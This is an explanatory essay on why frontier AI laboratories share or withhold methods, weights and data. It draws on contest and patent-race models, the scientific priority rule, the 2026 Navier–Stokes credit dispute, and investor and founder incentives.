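In a hypothetical race, four equal developers compete for a prize of 100, and their spending is fixed. One of them finds a method that makes its effort 1.2 times as effective. If it keeps the method secret, its chance of winning rises from 25 per cent to 1.2/4.2, or 28.6 per cent, which adds 3.6 to its expected winnings. If it shares the method, all four improve equally and its chance stays at 25 per cent.

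Sharing therefore leaves the developer 3.6 worse off unless it also enlarges the prize, perhaps because better models attract more customers. For the developer to gain from sharing, a quarter of the larger prize must exceed 28.6, so the prize must grow by more than 14.3 per cent. The threshold is 9.1 per cent with two developers and 17.6 per cent with ten, because more of a secret's value comes from rivals' losses when there are more rivals.

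Whether sharing benefits a method's owner also depends on the contest's *decisiveness*, meaning how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. Tullock's general formula represents this by raising each developer's effort to a power before comparing efforts. At a power of 3, an advantage of 1.2 becomes 1.2³, or 1.728. An owner that keeps its method secret then has a 36.5 per cent chance of winning, and sharing is better for the owner only if it enlarges the prize by more than about 46 per cent.

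| Power | Owner's chance if it keeps the method | How much the prize must grow for sharing to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure luck) | 25% | By any amount |
| 1 | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 32.4% | 29.7% |
| 3 | 36.5% | 46.2% |
| 10 | 67.4% | 169% |
| Infinite (the best always wins) | 100% | 300% |

Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021), in *From Monopoly to Competition*, interpret the power as a measure of how well those awarding the prize can observe the contestants' efforts. In the AI market, customers award much of the prize. If the interpretation holds there, public tests that make it easier to pick out the best model may also make the contest more decisive, and so discourage developers from sharing other things.

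Holding spending fixed overstates the benefit of sharing. Suppose the power is 1, the rivals know that one developer has an advantage, and all four can adjust their spending. The owner of the method raises its spending to 22.7, the others cut theirs to 17, and the owner's expected profit rises from 6.25 to 12.1. If the owner shared the method, the four would be equal again, each with an expected profit of a sixteenth of the prize. The prize would therefore have to almost double, to about 194, before the owner gained by sharing. Equal rivals spend more to win a larger prize, so they keep little of the increase as profit.

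### Why selling the improvement may not work

Charging rivals for the method could make sharing worthwhile. If spending is again fixed, the power is 1, and sharing enlarges the prize by 5 per cent, the owner's expected winnings would be 26.25, which is 2.3 less than if it kept the method secret. Each rival's expected winnings would rise from 23.8 to 26.25. If each rival paid the owner 1, all four would be better off than without sharing. In this example, some fee would achieve this whenever sharing enlarges the prize at all.

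*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) shows how such a deal can fail. Two firms race to develop a product, such as a vaccine, and the first to finish gets a fixed reward. They can use an old technology immediately or spend time looking for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent it and license it to its rival, or keep it secret.

A patent application reveals that the firm has found the technology. The rival may then stop looking for it and put all its effort into finishing with the old technology. This improves the rival's chance of winning without a licence, so it will pay less for one. If the firm keeps the discovery secret, the rival may waste months searching.

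A high reward makes concealment more attractive, because the licence fee doesn't rise in proportion to the value of winning. When the reward is too low, nobody does the research. At moderate levels firms do the research and license what they find, and at very high levels they may hide it, which slows progress for everyone. Concealment also requires strong protection for independent discoverers, so that a rival's patent can't easily stop a firm from using its own discovery. Without that protection, the fear of losing the technology to a rival's patent encourages firms to disclose. A laboratory that relies on secrecy instead of patents may also have to reveal much of a method to convince a buyer that it works.

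### When the best effort always wins

As the power rises towards infinity, Tullock's contest becomes an *all-pay auction*, in which the highest bidder always wins and everyone pays their bid. No fixed bid is safe. If one developer spends 40, its rival can win by spending 41, and they keep outbidding each other until one is better off dropping out. The other can then cut its spending to almost nothing, which makes it worthwhile for the one that dropped out to return.

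Players can only avoid being outbid in this way by being unpredictable. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) shows that two equal players will each choose a random amount between zero and the value of the prize. With a prize of 100, each spends 50 on average and neither expects a profit. Together they spend 100 on average, but in half of these contests they spend more than that.

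Tullock thought that players might overspend even on average. At a power of 3, four rivals would spend a total of 225 to win 100 under his formula. According to *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests*, he expected overspending whenever the power exceeded *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 4/3 with four players. Baye and colleagues proved that players can't overspend on average in a two-player equilibrium, because a player who expects to lose money can spend nothing. The formula fails at high powers, so the example of the shared method held spending fixed.

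They compared their result with a 1989 experiment by Millner and Pratt, in which pairs of people competed for $8. At a power of 1, the pairs spent 56 per cent of the prize on average, close to the predicted 50 per cent. At a power of 3, they spent 84 per cent, far less than the 150 per cent that Tullock's formula gives. People spent more when the contest was more decisive, but on average still less than the full prize.

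People do not always spend so carefully. Morgan and colleagues list earlier experiments at a power of 1 in which average spending ranged from about two thirds to more than three and a half times the predicted amount. In one of these, groups of more than two spent more in total than the prize was worth.

In an all-pay auction, a developer gains nothing by sharing its method with equal rivals unless they pay for it. If it shared, its expected profit would be zero whatever the size of the prize, because the four developers would, on average, spend as much in total as the prize was worth. If it kept the method, it could be sure of winning by spending slightly more than 83.3, because its rivals would never spend more than 100. Its profit would then be nearly 16.7.

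### Races to finish first

In patent-race models, the first firm to succeed takes the prize. In Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm's investment gives it some chance of success at every moment. Its chance of finishing first is its own rate of success divided by the total for all the firms. This is the same as Tullock's lottery, except that more investment also brings the discovery forward.

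Suppose a firm working alone would take four years on average to succeed. With four firms working independently, the first success would come after an average of twelve months, and a fifth firm would shorten that by 2.4 months, to 9.6. The fifth firm would have a 20 per cent chance of winning the whole prize, but almost all of its expected winnings would come from the other four, whose chances would each fall from 25 to 20 per cent.

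Loury found that, for this reason, each firm invests more than would be best for the firms as a group, and too many firms enter. Adding firms makes each one invest less, but the first success still comes sooner, which may benefit customers. The model's argument against racing is that firms duplicate work, and this argument would be weaker if an earlier discovery were worth much more to the public than to the winner.

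In Loury's model, firms invest once and then wait. In a longer race, they can see who is ahead and respond. Suppose a leader needs two more steps and its rival needs four. If progress is predictable and the leader can match any burst of effort, the rival has no reason to keep spending. Once the rival gives up, the leader can go at whatever pace suits it. Harris and Vickers (1985) found in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* that the winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only competitor.

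Uncertainty gives the follower a reason to continue, because the leader may get stuck. In Harris and Vickers's model, *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. Experiments support the second result better than the first. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) found that people invested most when they were level. *Racing with uncertainty*, an experiment with the same title as the 1987 model it was designed to test, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and that a widening gap did not turn the race into a monopoly.

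When one side gives up, less money is wasted. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that in contests fought as a series of battles, like a best-of-five match, expected total effort is always less than the value of the prize. More money is wasted when the competitors are nearly tied. If the patent-race models are even roughly right, laboratories that release flagship models eight days apart with almost equal scores have the strongest reasons to spend heavily.

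They also have the most to lose by sharing. Suppose three leaders are level and a fourth developer has only a fifth of their effective effort. At a power of 1, if the fourth developer kept private a method that made its effort 1.2 times as effective, its chance of winning would rise from 6.25 to 7.4 per cent, which is worth 1.2 on a prize of 100. If publishing the method earned it 2 in reputation or new customers, it should publish. One of four level rivals would give up 3.6 by publishing, so the same 2 would not be enough. This fits with the makers of open-weight models being some months behind the leaders, though companies may release weights for other reasons.

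The willingness to share can also change during a race. *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development* finds that if the trailing firm never drops out, firms have less reason to share interim results as they approach the end. Early on, a shared result has little effect on who will win. If the trailing firm is likely to drop out, the incentive to share may increase instead. In the model of *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), no firm discloses an interim success after a certain point. A laboratory that once published freely may therefore stop because it thinks the race is nearly over, even if its values haven't changed.

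### Where the models fit AI badly

In the basic models, the loser gets nothing, but second place in AI pays very well, as the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic show. *Search Contests* (2026) gives competition among AI laboratories as an example of a contest in which the prize is not fixed and more than one competitor can profit. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which adds a risk of disaster, both firms earn money throughout the race, and each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's improves.

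Sharing pays more easily when developers compete for only part of the reward. If the four developers with fixed spending split half of the 100 equally whatever happens and compete only for the other half, the prize has to grow by only 7.1 per cent for sharing to pay at a power of 1, and by 23 per cent at a power of 3. These are half the earlier thresholds, because winning affects only half the money. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also treats half of the final value as contested, and sets the decisiveness so that a laboratory a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win 55 per cent of the time.

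Laboratories also recover part of their costs by selling access to their models while they race, which can lead them to spend more. If each of the four developers got back half of whatever it spent, it would double its spending to 37.5. The four would spend 150 in total on a prize of 100, yet each would still expect the same profit of 6.25. Spending that looks too high for the prize may therefore be reasonable if customers are paying for much of it. The calculation leaves out the risk that sales fall short while developers still have to pay for their computing contracts.

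The race also continues after one company wins. Customers soon move their spending to newer models, so a laboratory that loses one round can compete again within months, using many of the same chips, staff and methods. A developer that expects to face the same rivals again has a reason to share that it wouldn't have in a single contest, because those rivals may share something in return. But it also has a reason to hold back, because the revenue from winning this round can pay for more computing power in the next.

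## Why researchers, founders and investors back whole systems

The contest models treat a laboratory as one player with one payoff. In practice, researchers choose what to work on, founders choose what kind of company to start, and investors choose whom to fund. None of them receives all of the laboratory's profit or bears all of its loss, so each may have their own reasons to prefer a whole system to a shared component.

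### Credit for finishing first

Once a scientist publishes a discovery, anyone can use it, so the scientist's main reward is recognition. By custom, nearly all of that recognition goes to whoever made the discovery first. The sociologist Robert Merton analysed this *priority rule* in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). Scientists had fought over priority for centuries, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. Merton thought these disputes arose because scientists honour originality above everything else, not because they are vain, so even modest scientists feel wronged when someone else gets the credit for an idea they had first.

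The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994) why the rule might be sensible. A funder can't easily see how hard a scientist has worked, but can see who published first. Discovering the same thing a second time adds little, so there is little reason to pay for it. And because scientists have to publish to get the credit, results come out quickly. But someone who does years of good work and comes second may get almost nothing. Universities reduce that loss by also paying scientists to teach, whether or not they publish first.

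The rule encourages scientists to share finished results and hide unfinished ones. A half-complete proof or a cleaned dataset may be what a rival needs to finish first. A scientist who waits to share it may get credit for the whole result, but one who shares it early might get only a line in the acknowledgements.

Some parts bring a lot of credit. *Nature* reported in 2014 that the most cited paper of all time, with more than 300,000 citations, was a 1951 description of a way to measure protein in a solution. Under the priority rule, researchers get credit for a method with a name and a clear author, but little for making other people's methods fit together, because it is hard to say who did that first or exactly what they discovered.

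Hanson complained that academics cared more about papers than working systems, including when it came to Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that other AI projects could have built on. Connecting a program to Cyc might take months and would benefit the Cyc team as much as the person who did it, while a researcher who wrote a new program, even a worse one, could publish a paper about it.

### Many architectures and few contributors

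Long before the frontier laboratories existed, a small community of researchers was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the mental work people can. Many of them designed *cognitive architectures*, fixed arrangements of memory, perception and decision-making meant to support every kind of thinking.

Allen Newell and two of his students, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, created Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. It runs on if-then rules. When the rules don't determine what to do next, the program treats the choice as a smaller problem, solves it and stores the solution as a new rule. At the same university, the psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R, which is meant to reproduce human behaviour in detail, including how long people take to recall a fact. OpenCog, an open-source project that Ben Goertzel launched in 2008, keeps its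 knowledge in one large network that many algorithms can read and change.

These three were among several hundred cognitive architectures, according to *40 Years of Cognitive Architectures* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2020), which surveyed 84, of which 49 were still in active development. The core of each architecture came mostly from its founders, their students and a few close collaborators. ACT-R attracted many outside users, but they mostly built models of particular tasks on top of it and left the core alone. Learning someone else's architecture takes months, and improving it strengthens that person's claim to have found the right theory of the mind. Researchers who build their own have at least a small chance that their own theory will prove right.

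In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, a leading ACT-R researcher, tried to write down what their architectures had in common. Their paper, *A Standard Model of the Mind*, found a fair amount of agreement, such as a working memory that connects separate long-term stores for facts and skills. It gave the field a shared vocabulary but not shared code, and the groups went on developing their own programs.

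Most AI researchers adopted the transformer without any agreement to do so. It got better results on tests they already used, so switching to it helped them publish. Researchers will evidently build on a shared component when it improves their own results right away, but they are much less willing to when the benefit arrives only after everyone else has joined.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million to anyone who proves that their solutions always stay smooth, or finds a case in which they break down. In 2026 Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were working toward such a case through the Euler equations, a simpler version without the fluid's internal friction. It was a personal collaboration, and they used AI tools from both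 Anthropic and OpenAI.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems, and it set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. The successful group, about 10,000 AI agents running at once, took 88 hours to prove that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Another OpenAI model then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the rumours were about Anthropic's models and that OpenAI was curious whether its own could do the same, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

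NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) calculates that the Navier–Stokes work would have cost about $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices, and the whole effort $15–20 million. OpenAI's own costs were presumably lower, but it probably still spent more than the $1 million prize. It said it did not intend to claim the prize and that its aim was to report how much its models had improved. Both companies were then preparing to sell shares to the public, and solving a famous problem is an advertisement that customers and investors can understand without following the mathematics.

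The two sides disagree about what happened when OpenAI contacted the mathematicians on 6 September. Buckmaster says that OpenAI offered him authorship of its Navier–Stokes paper on condition that he drop Alpöge. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who led the talks, denies asking anyone to remove Alpöge from his own work. He says he thought it would be inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's paper. Bubeck's opening message offered the pair "all the academic accolades" and described the proof as needing very little human input. TNW notes that nobody has independently checked either account.

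Even by Bubeck's account, the rivalry between the companies hindered collaboration. He says he wanted to let the pair use OpenAI's internal model to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but didn't know how to give it to someone who worked for Anthropic. His message also suggests that OpenAI cared less about academic credit than about showing what its model could do, so it matters how much humans helped. Buckmaster disputes the claim that they helped very little, and OpenAI's own description partly supports him. Its staff moved agents onto the problem once it looked promising, gave them an earlier solution to start from and passed the best ideas between groups. But Bubeck says nobody on the team knew enough about fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics.

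Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their Euler results 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Quanta Magazine reports, in papers that Buckmaster admits he rushed. OpenAI acknowledged that they were first on that problem. But the approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who worked out how to make the equations break down by applying an external force. Córdoba told Scientific American that the two were "a little bit in shock". They had published a shared component, and others used it to finish first. Buckmaster credited them generously in public, but they hardly appear in the wider argument. Murgia, in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, describes a controversy over whether the credit belongs to OpenAI or to Buckmaster and Alpöge.

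Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement complaining of "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI then set up an advisory group to help it review and explain new results, but specified that the group would have no say in how fast the company pursued them.

The dispute has also made Buckmaster more secretive. He still uses AI tools but keeps ideas he considers original out of them, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'*. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool throughout the project. OpenAI says it saw none of their work before the pair released it, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

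A few weeks later, the two companies both disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how slow any method for solving certain logical puzzles must be. Both dated the discovery to 16 October, and Mowshowitz notes that the two disproofs reach roughly the same bound. Merton called such cases "multiples" and thought they were the normal pattern in science. If one company had shared its progress, the other could have skipped the work, but it would then have had no result of its own to announce.

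### What laboratories pay for

Researchers can now win large sums of money as well as credit. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Such offers are very rare, but ordinary pay has also risen a lot. The *Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's average stock-based pay in 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee. By comparison, a graduate student on a US National Science Foundation fellowship received $37,000 a year.

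Much of this pay comes as shares, which are worth more if the whole company does well. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million when investors valued the company at $965 billion would have had about $1.8 million, ignoring dilution from any new shares. If that employee invents a better training method, publishing it might earn them citations and job offers. Keeping it inside the company may raise the share price, and the employee loses less by doing so than they once would have, because colleagues and managers will know who had the idea.

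Companies pay researchers so much partly to keep their methods private. A researcher who moves to a competitor takes useful knowledge along, including what the company has chosen not to publish. Anthropic's stock-market filing lists the possible loss of key staff as a risk, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

These sums don't prove that researchers work on whole systems for the money. Frontier laboratories also have the most chips, and someone who wants to study the most capable models may be unable to do so anywhere else. But a researcher who chooses to maintain a public dataset now gives up far more than one did ten years ago.

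### Founders who did not trust the leader

Several of today's frontier laboratories exist because their founders did not trust whoever was ahead. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, then the best-known company working towards AGI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI. If it was coming anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

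OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised to publish freely, but its founders had doubts almost immediately. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote to the others that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and that it was fine not to share the science. Elon Musk, another founder, agreed with him.

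By 2017 they had also concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and they argued about who would control a company that could raise it. Sutskever and Greg Brockman emailed Musk that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, so it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become the dictator. They also questioned Altman's motives. Musk left the board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023.

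Anthropic's seven founders also left OpenAI, and started their company in 2021. According to Murgia, they believed AI needed a more responsible steward. Sutskever left in 2024, some months after he and other directors tried and failed to remove Altman. His new company, Safe Superintelligence, planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, though when she left OpenAI she had said only that she wanted time for her own exploration.

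Sutskever testified in a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI's board had discussed merging with Anthropic during the attempt to remove Altman. A merger would have left one fewer competitor, but the talks failed.

To a founder who fears the leading developer, sharing components can seem likely to help that developer more than its rivals. Someone worried about Google in 2015 could have developed better training methods and published them, but Google had more computing power than almost anyone and would have gained more from them than most. Publishing methods helps rivals catch up only if methods are what they lack. Once OpenAI's founders decided that computing power mattered more, they had a reason to raise money and keep their results private, even though their opinion of Google had not changed.

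### The argument for a careful developer at the frontier

Founders who worry about AI need to explain why they build it. Anthropic set out its reasons in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). Powerful AI is likely to arrive whether or not any particular company builds it. Some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to those models. Governments, customers and rivals also pay more attention to a company with a leading model, so it can influence the standards that others follow.

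So a careful company shouldn't drop out alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while competitors continued (Fortune, 2026).

Critics reply that every founder who acts on this reasoning adds another competitor. In Tullock's simplest contest, a fourth equal developer raises total spending from 66.7 to 75 per cent of the prize, although each spends less than before. A newcomer that is safer than the others could still reduce the overall risk, despite the extra haste. Suppose that each of three developers would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it won, and that a fourth, with only a 10 per cent chance, enters and is as likely to win as the rest. The overall risk falls from 20 to 17.5 per cent. But if the added competition makes all four hurry and raises the risk from each by a seventh, the overall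 risk returns to 20 per cent, and any larger increase leaves it higher than if the careful developer had stayed out.

Nobody has measured either number, so the argument depends on the visible evidence of Anthropic's influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted written safety frameworks within a year of Anthropic's, which supports the argument. But Anthropic weakened its own framework in 2026, citing pressure from competitors as one reason. Fortune describes the new version as a commitment to transparency and to matching rivals' safety efforts, which would mean Anthropic is following a standard at least as much as setting one.

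A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed how quickly a customer can replace a supplier that refuses some uses of its product. In February 2026 Anthropic objected to the Pentagon using AI for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance, and the Trump administration publicly cut ties with it. Murgia writes that OpenAI signed its own deal within hours, and that Google followed. OpenAI said it had negotiated safeguards independently, so its deal may not have allowed everything Anthropic had objected to.

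Any company can also reason this way. Murgia finds that each company believes it should be the one to develop powerful AI because its rival is flawed. A former Anthropic researcher told her that one motive was "fear that the next guy will do it even worse". The companies can't all be more careful than the rest, and founders are poor judges of which one is. People outside the companies have become less willing to trust a company's claim to be more careful. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped to create it.

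Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still believes a company can compete and be careful at the same time. On the day of the listing, he compared AI development to a car that had been going 60 miles per hour and could now go 200. He suggested driving at 90, which is still 50% faster than before, and using the rest of the gain to build the model properly.

### Why investors prefer a few enormous winners

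Investors in young technology companies expect most of their investments to disappoint. Benedict Evans's *In Praise of Failure* (2016) cites data from Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture capital funds, on thousands of investments made between 1985 and 2014. About 6 per cent produced around 60 per cent of total returns.

Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of twenty companies. Ten fail, nine return what the fund paid, and one returns fifty times as much. The fund turns $100 million into $295 million. If the last company had instead been a dependable supplier that doubled the fund's $5 million, the fund would have ended with $55 million. Investors who expect results like these look for companies that could return fifty times the investment, even if they are likely to fail. A company that makes a useful part and gives it away can't offer that return, however likely it is to succeed.

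High fixed costs also favour large companies. If a model costs $1 billion to train and each unit of use costs another $1 to provide, a company that sells 100 million units has an average cost of $11 per unit. With a billion units, the average is $2. The larger company can charge less than its rival's costs and still make a profit, so investors have a reason to back the company that seems likely to get the most customers. This effect is weaker when models go out of date within months, because the leader has to pay the fixed cost again.

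The largest sums now come from stock market investors rather than venture funds. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The company was already worth over a trillion dollars, so buyers could not expect fifty times their money. Their investment depended on Anthropic remaining one of the few leading developers.

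### What the filings tell investors

Anthropic's filing shows why they might think this a reasonable bet. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 13 times the $1.2 billion of a year earlier, according to figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The filing also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months, but this is a poor guide to how the business is doing because, as Mowshowitz explains, it came from revaluing notes issued to investors, which rose in value along with the company. Cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion, and Anthropic had $131 billion left of the $141 billion it had raised. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it will need much more revenue to meet them.

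The following quarter suggests that a small change in quality can matter a lot. Revenue rose 45 per cent from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz considers this disappointing by Anthropic's standards, and says the company struggled against OpenAI because its models had become relatively less useful in practice. Growth picked up again after it released Claude Opus 5.5. Seasonal effects may have contributed to the slowdown, and one quarter is thin evidence. But an investor who saw the slowdown would probably not ask Anthropic to give competitors its best methods.

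OpenAI is in the same position. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note written after both companies had submitted confidential draft filings to the regulator, predicted that investors would use the profit margin in Anthropic's filing as a benchmark for pricing OpenAI's shares. Bad news in either filing would also affect the other company. Executives at each company therefore have to judge their results against their closest rival's as well as on their own merits.

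The same note scores frontier AI companies out of ten on five qualities. Revenue quality counts for 25 per cent of the total, compute independence for 15, and capital efficiency, governance and "moat durability" (how long a company can keep competitors out) for 20 each. Anthropic gets 8.2 overall. There are no points for making the whole field more productive. If a company published its methods and lost two points on moat durability, its total would fall by 0.4 unless it gained points on another quality, for example by attracting better customers.

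Some analysts think success depends on more than having the best model. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the key question is whether Anthropic and OpenAI can stay ahead through better products, relationships with business customers and performance that those customers trust. A company that competes this way could share more of its research with less risk, since rivals can't copy its customer relationships by reading its papers.

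Anthropic's share price puts pressure on the company to race, even though shareholders can't order it to. As a public benefit corporation, it is legally required to balance profit against the public good, and its founders hold a special class of shares that leaves public shareholders with no say in how they run it. But if the share price falls, the company can buy less computing power and attract fewer researchers with its shares, so the founders have reason to care about the price. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

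### Parts that do pay

Some of the surest profits in AI go to companies that supply parts. Nvidia made a profit of $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025. Its chips are useful to every laboratory, so it can profit whichever one wins. Cloud companies are in a similar position. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

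Even a competitor may prefer reliable income to a better chance of winning. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is renting Anthropic computing power that it could have used to train xAI's own models. Once all of it is available, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is nearly half of its annualized revenue as of late November.

Supplying training data can also be a good business, as long as customers trust the supplier to stay neutral. Scale AI organised the human workers who label and write training examples for several laboratories. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the company, and reports soon followed that Google and OpenAI were cutting back their work with it. A laboratory's orders for training data reveal what it is trying to teach its next model, and neither Google nor OpenAI wanted a competitor to own part of the company that filled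 those orders.

Software makers who give away their code can still charge customers to run it for them, but someone who publishes a training method has nothing similar to sell.

Suppliers of chips and computing power do best when many developers try to build whole systems, and some suppliers fund developers to keep it that way. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing power, which runs on Nvidia's chips. A supplier that funds its own customers can profit from their purchases even if none of them wins the race.

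## What laboratories share and what they keep

Every frontier laboratory shares some of its work. As of December 2026, the leading American companies share much of the software around their models and many of their safety tests, but keep their training methods, training data and the weights of their best models secret. Several Chinese companies also release weights. Laboratories have mostly become more secretive since 2023, though competitors now cooperate more on software standards.

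### Training methods

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, its paper gave the number of weights (175 billion), the layout of the network and the share of training data from each source. Other teams with enough chips could build something similar, and several did. The company's report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left all of this out. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time and that safety would matter more later. Google stated the size of PaLM in 2022 but withheld the size of PaLM 2 a year later.

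In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former researchers said the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its rules so that its teams could keep contributing to research.

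DeepMind may have lost some staff because of its new publication rules. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki showing that DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki thinks the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care most about research. But 60 per cent of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which also keep their methods secret, so a wish to publish can't explain most of these moves. Current and former staff also mentioned large cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in a company about to list.

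The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more broadly. It gives a company up to 100 points, one for each item it makes public, such as the sources of its data or the energy it used in training. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of just under 41, down from 58 in 2024. They changed many of the items and added secretive companies such as xAI, which got only 14, so the averages are not strictly comparable. But most of the companies scored in both years also lost points. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while Anthropic lost 5 and Google 6. Some companies stopped publishing particular facts. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

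Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models. They said more about test results, though often too little for anyone else to repeat the tests. Later exceptions include OpenAI's publication of its pretraining record in November 2026.

DeepSeek still publishes detailed papers about its algorithms, including one in *Nature* in 2025 on its reasoning model R1. Even so, among companies that have released weights, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 on the index, while IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81.

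### Weights

The Chinese companies that release weights include DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, which released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens for the text customers send and $10 per million for the answers, a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charge for their latest flagships. Anyone with enough chips can instead download the weights and run the model themselves.

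Moonshot says it deliberately limited the model's offensive hacking ability because it does not want to release weights that advance what AI can do in cyberattacks. It plans to raise that ability gradually so that people defending computer systems can benefit. Alibaba, which became known in AI for its open weights, did not release the weights of its November flagship model.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It let users see the models' full reasoning, which it hides in its commercial products, but both models were weaker than the ones it was selling. xAI has likewise released older versions of Grok after replacing them with newer ones.

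Meta has moved furthest in the other direction. From 2023 it released the weights of its Llama models, always with some conditions. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed special permission, which mainly affected Meta's largest competitors. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a long defence of open models, in which he said Meta could afford to give Llama away because selling access to models was not its business. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, without releasing the weights. It now sells access to models such as Muse Ember.

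Zuckerberg gave safety as a reason for caution about openness, but Meta had also begun selling models, which removed the business reason he had given for being open. An outsider who knew only that Meta had started charging for access would have predicted that it would become less open.

### Distillation

Keeping a model's weights secret does not protect it from distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's output. In the original version, which the Google researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible answer. If the teacher assigns a picture probabilities of 90 per cent for dog, 9 per cent for wolf and 1 per cent for car, the student also learns that dogs look more like wolves than like cars.

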